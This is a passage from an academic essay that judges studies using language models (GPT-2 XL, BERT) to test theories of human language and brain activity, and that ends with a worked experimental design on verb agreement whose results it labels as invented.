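The study tests a prediction from errors to lesions, not a mechanism, and it uses patients to evaluate the model, so it teaches us little about people. Its best evidence about mechanism is a difference. The damaged models made far fewer errors of sound than patients, probably because they work with whole words and pieces of words, while people have to assemble speech sounds. Fridriksson and colleagues suggest reversing the method by finding the damage to a model that best reproduces a given patient's errors. That search would be informative if the matched model then predicted something new about the patient, such as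 errors on a different test. (Two of the researchers have ownership interests in companies that hold patents related to the method.)

### Choosing sentences that change brain activity

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, tested new predictions on new people. They first scanned five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences, then fitted a regression that predicted the average response of the brain's language network from activations in one middle layer of GPT-2 XL.

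They used the regression to rank about 1.8 million other sentences, and chose the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. The high group included "Turin loves me not, nor will" and the low group included "We were sitting on the couch". Three new people read all 500, mixed with the original 1,000. Compared with the original sentences, the response was 85.7% higher for the high group and 97.5% lower for the low group. Four more people read the sentences in blocks of one kind, and the differences were in the same directions but smaller, at 12.9% and 56.6%.

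The predictions also worked for individual sentences. Predicted and measured responses had a correlation of 0.43, while even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.62 because of differences between people and noise in the scans. The choice of sentence was a real intervention on people, since it changed their brain activity.

But it doesn't show that GPT-2 XL and the brain process sentences in the same way. The language network responded more strongly to sentences that people rated as uncommon, implausible or ungrammatical, so any system that can recognise an odd sentence might have made similar choices. Predictions also remained good when the researchers replaced GPT-2 XL with BERT-large, which uses the words on both sides of each position rather than only the earlier ones. The model's success therefore doesn't identify the brain's mechanism. Astronomers had the same problem. In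 *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt say that Brahe's model, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, was as accurate as Copernicus's.

Tuckute and colleagues changed what people read, but not the model's internal activity. Interventions on the model could help explain why its predictions succeed. Toneva describes a case where models trained only on text predicted activity in the auditory cortex. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so the models might have succeeded by tracking word length. When Toneva's group disrupted the information about word length inside a model, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

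Researchers could do the same with the sentence-selection model by removing information about how unusual a sentence is and checking whether the predictions still hold. If the predictions failed, we would know that they relied on that information, but not whether the brain and the model compute it by the same steps.

### Jealousy without new human data

In their April 2026 jealousy study, Shou and Guan used steering to test what affects models' judgements, but they didn't test any people, so their comparison with people relies entirely on earlier publications. They adapted their scenes from psychology experiments and gave each one a "correct" rating using a rule based on theory. Jealousy was 5 if a rival did better at something important to the character, 2 if the rival did better at something unimportant, and 1 if nobody did better.

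Those publications raise the question of how the rival's success and the activity's importance combine. Shou and Guan describe success as a trigger and importance as an amplifier that has little effect without the trigger, but the formula they fitted to the models' activations simply adds the two factors.

These accounts make different predictions. In one study that Shou and Guan cite, people's envy rose from 1.0 to 2.1 when someone did better in an unimportant area, and to 4.0 when the area mattered, so importance added 1.9 points. If the factors add up, importance should also add 1.9 points when nobody has done better, giving 2.9. If importance only amplifies the effect of someone doing better, envy should stay near 1.0, which is closer to what they report from another experiment on people.

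People and models could easily rate the same scenes, and both formulas could be compared on their ratings. If the amplifier formula fitted better for both people and models, the match would be more specific than the present one, though models may have learned the pattern from human writing. For now, the study offers a hypothesis about how people's jealousy combines the two factors.

### Changing what a model learns from

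Interventions on a trained model can show what it uses, but not how it acquired an ability. Suppose patching identifies an attention head that a model needs for phrases like "a beautiful five days". The model might have learned these phrases from direct examples or generalized from related ones, and the head could look the same in both cases.

Controlled training can separate these explanations. Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained models without the phrases, and the models could still handle them, so direct examples are not necessary, at least for this kind of learner. A careful experiment would also train models on text with the same amount of unrelated material removed, to check whether having less text makes a difference, and would use several random seeds.

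Retraining and patching work well together. If researchers patched the retrained models and found that phrases like "a beautiful five days" depended on the same heads as "a few days", they would have evidence of both what the models learned from and how they use what they learned.

This counts against the claim that nobody could learn the phrase without hearing it, but children may still learn it in another way. The amount of training text also matters, and Ladyman and Nefdt mention the BabyLM challenge, which limits it to roughly what a child might hear. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) considers using current models to test whether a theory of human learning could explain how people acquire a pattern from a given body of text. It concludes that these models can currently give only "quite limited" help.

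### One design from start to finish

This example, with invented results, shows how a finding about agreement could carry over from a model to people. The test uses sentences that begin "The cabinets that the key almost always", where the next word should be "opens" to agree with "key". The plural "cabinets" may lead a model or a person to choose "open" instead.

To find the mechanism in one model, the researchers use path patching. They change only what the last token, "always", retrieves directly from "key", replacing it with the value from a run with "keys". This closes 80% of the gap between the singular and plural results. Changing the activations at "almost", where the model might keep a running record, closes only 5%. So the model mostly retrieves the information directly from the noun. This isn't surprising for a transformer, so the researchers also need to find out what the model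 uses to select the noun.

When the model wrongly prefers "open", an attention head has retrieved information from "cabinets". This happens much less after "She painted the cabinets that the key almost always", where "cabinets" is an object instead of a subject. Shifting the activation at "cabinets" in this sentence along the direction that separates subjects from objects makes the head retrieve from "cabinets" again, and the error returns. A random shift of the same size has no effect. This suggests that the head retrieves from subjects, not just any noun.

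The researchers repeat the test in different model families and in copies trained from different seeds. They also train some models on text that contains no sentences of this type whose two nouns differ in number. If the pattern still appears in these models, they can't have copied it from people's mistakes in such sentences.

The researchers derive a prediction about people that rival accounts contradict, and they write down what each account predicts before they test anyone. If people also search for a subject, "cabinets" should add more errors when it is itself a subject. The added errors are those beyond what people make when the sentence has "cabinet" instead.

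| How people choose the verb | "The cabinets that the key..." | "She painted the cabinets that the key..." |
|---|---|---|
| They keep a running record, which resets at "key" | No extra errors | No extra errors |
| They search memory for any noun | Extra errors | Just as many extra errors |
| They search memory for a subject | Extra errors | Fewer extra errors |

**Test it on people.** Two hundred people read the beginnings of sentences and quickly choose "opens" or "open". Each person sees 12 sentences of each type with a plural first noun and 12 with a singular one, and never sees two versions of the same sentence. They make errors 6% of the time after "The cabinets", 3% after "She painted the cabinets", and 2% after either singular version. The difference in extra errors is

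$$(6 - 2) - (3 - 2) = 3 \text{ percentage points}$$

If all the answers were independent, the standard error would be about 0.7 points. The analysis also has to allow for differences between people and between sentences, which could make the standard error larger.

This result would count against the other two accounts in the table, but it might not rule out other explanations. "The cabinets" also comes first in its sentence, and people may remember the first noun better. The researchers could test this by starting both types of sentence with a phrase such as "After the party".

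Psycholinguists could run this experiment on people without a language model. The interventions would help them choose which sentences to compare, and would be most useful if they led to a comparison nobody had already made. If people made just as many extra errors after "She painted the cabinets", the finding would still be true of the models, but the hypothesis that people search for a subject in the same way would be wrong.
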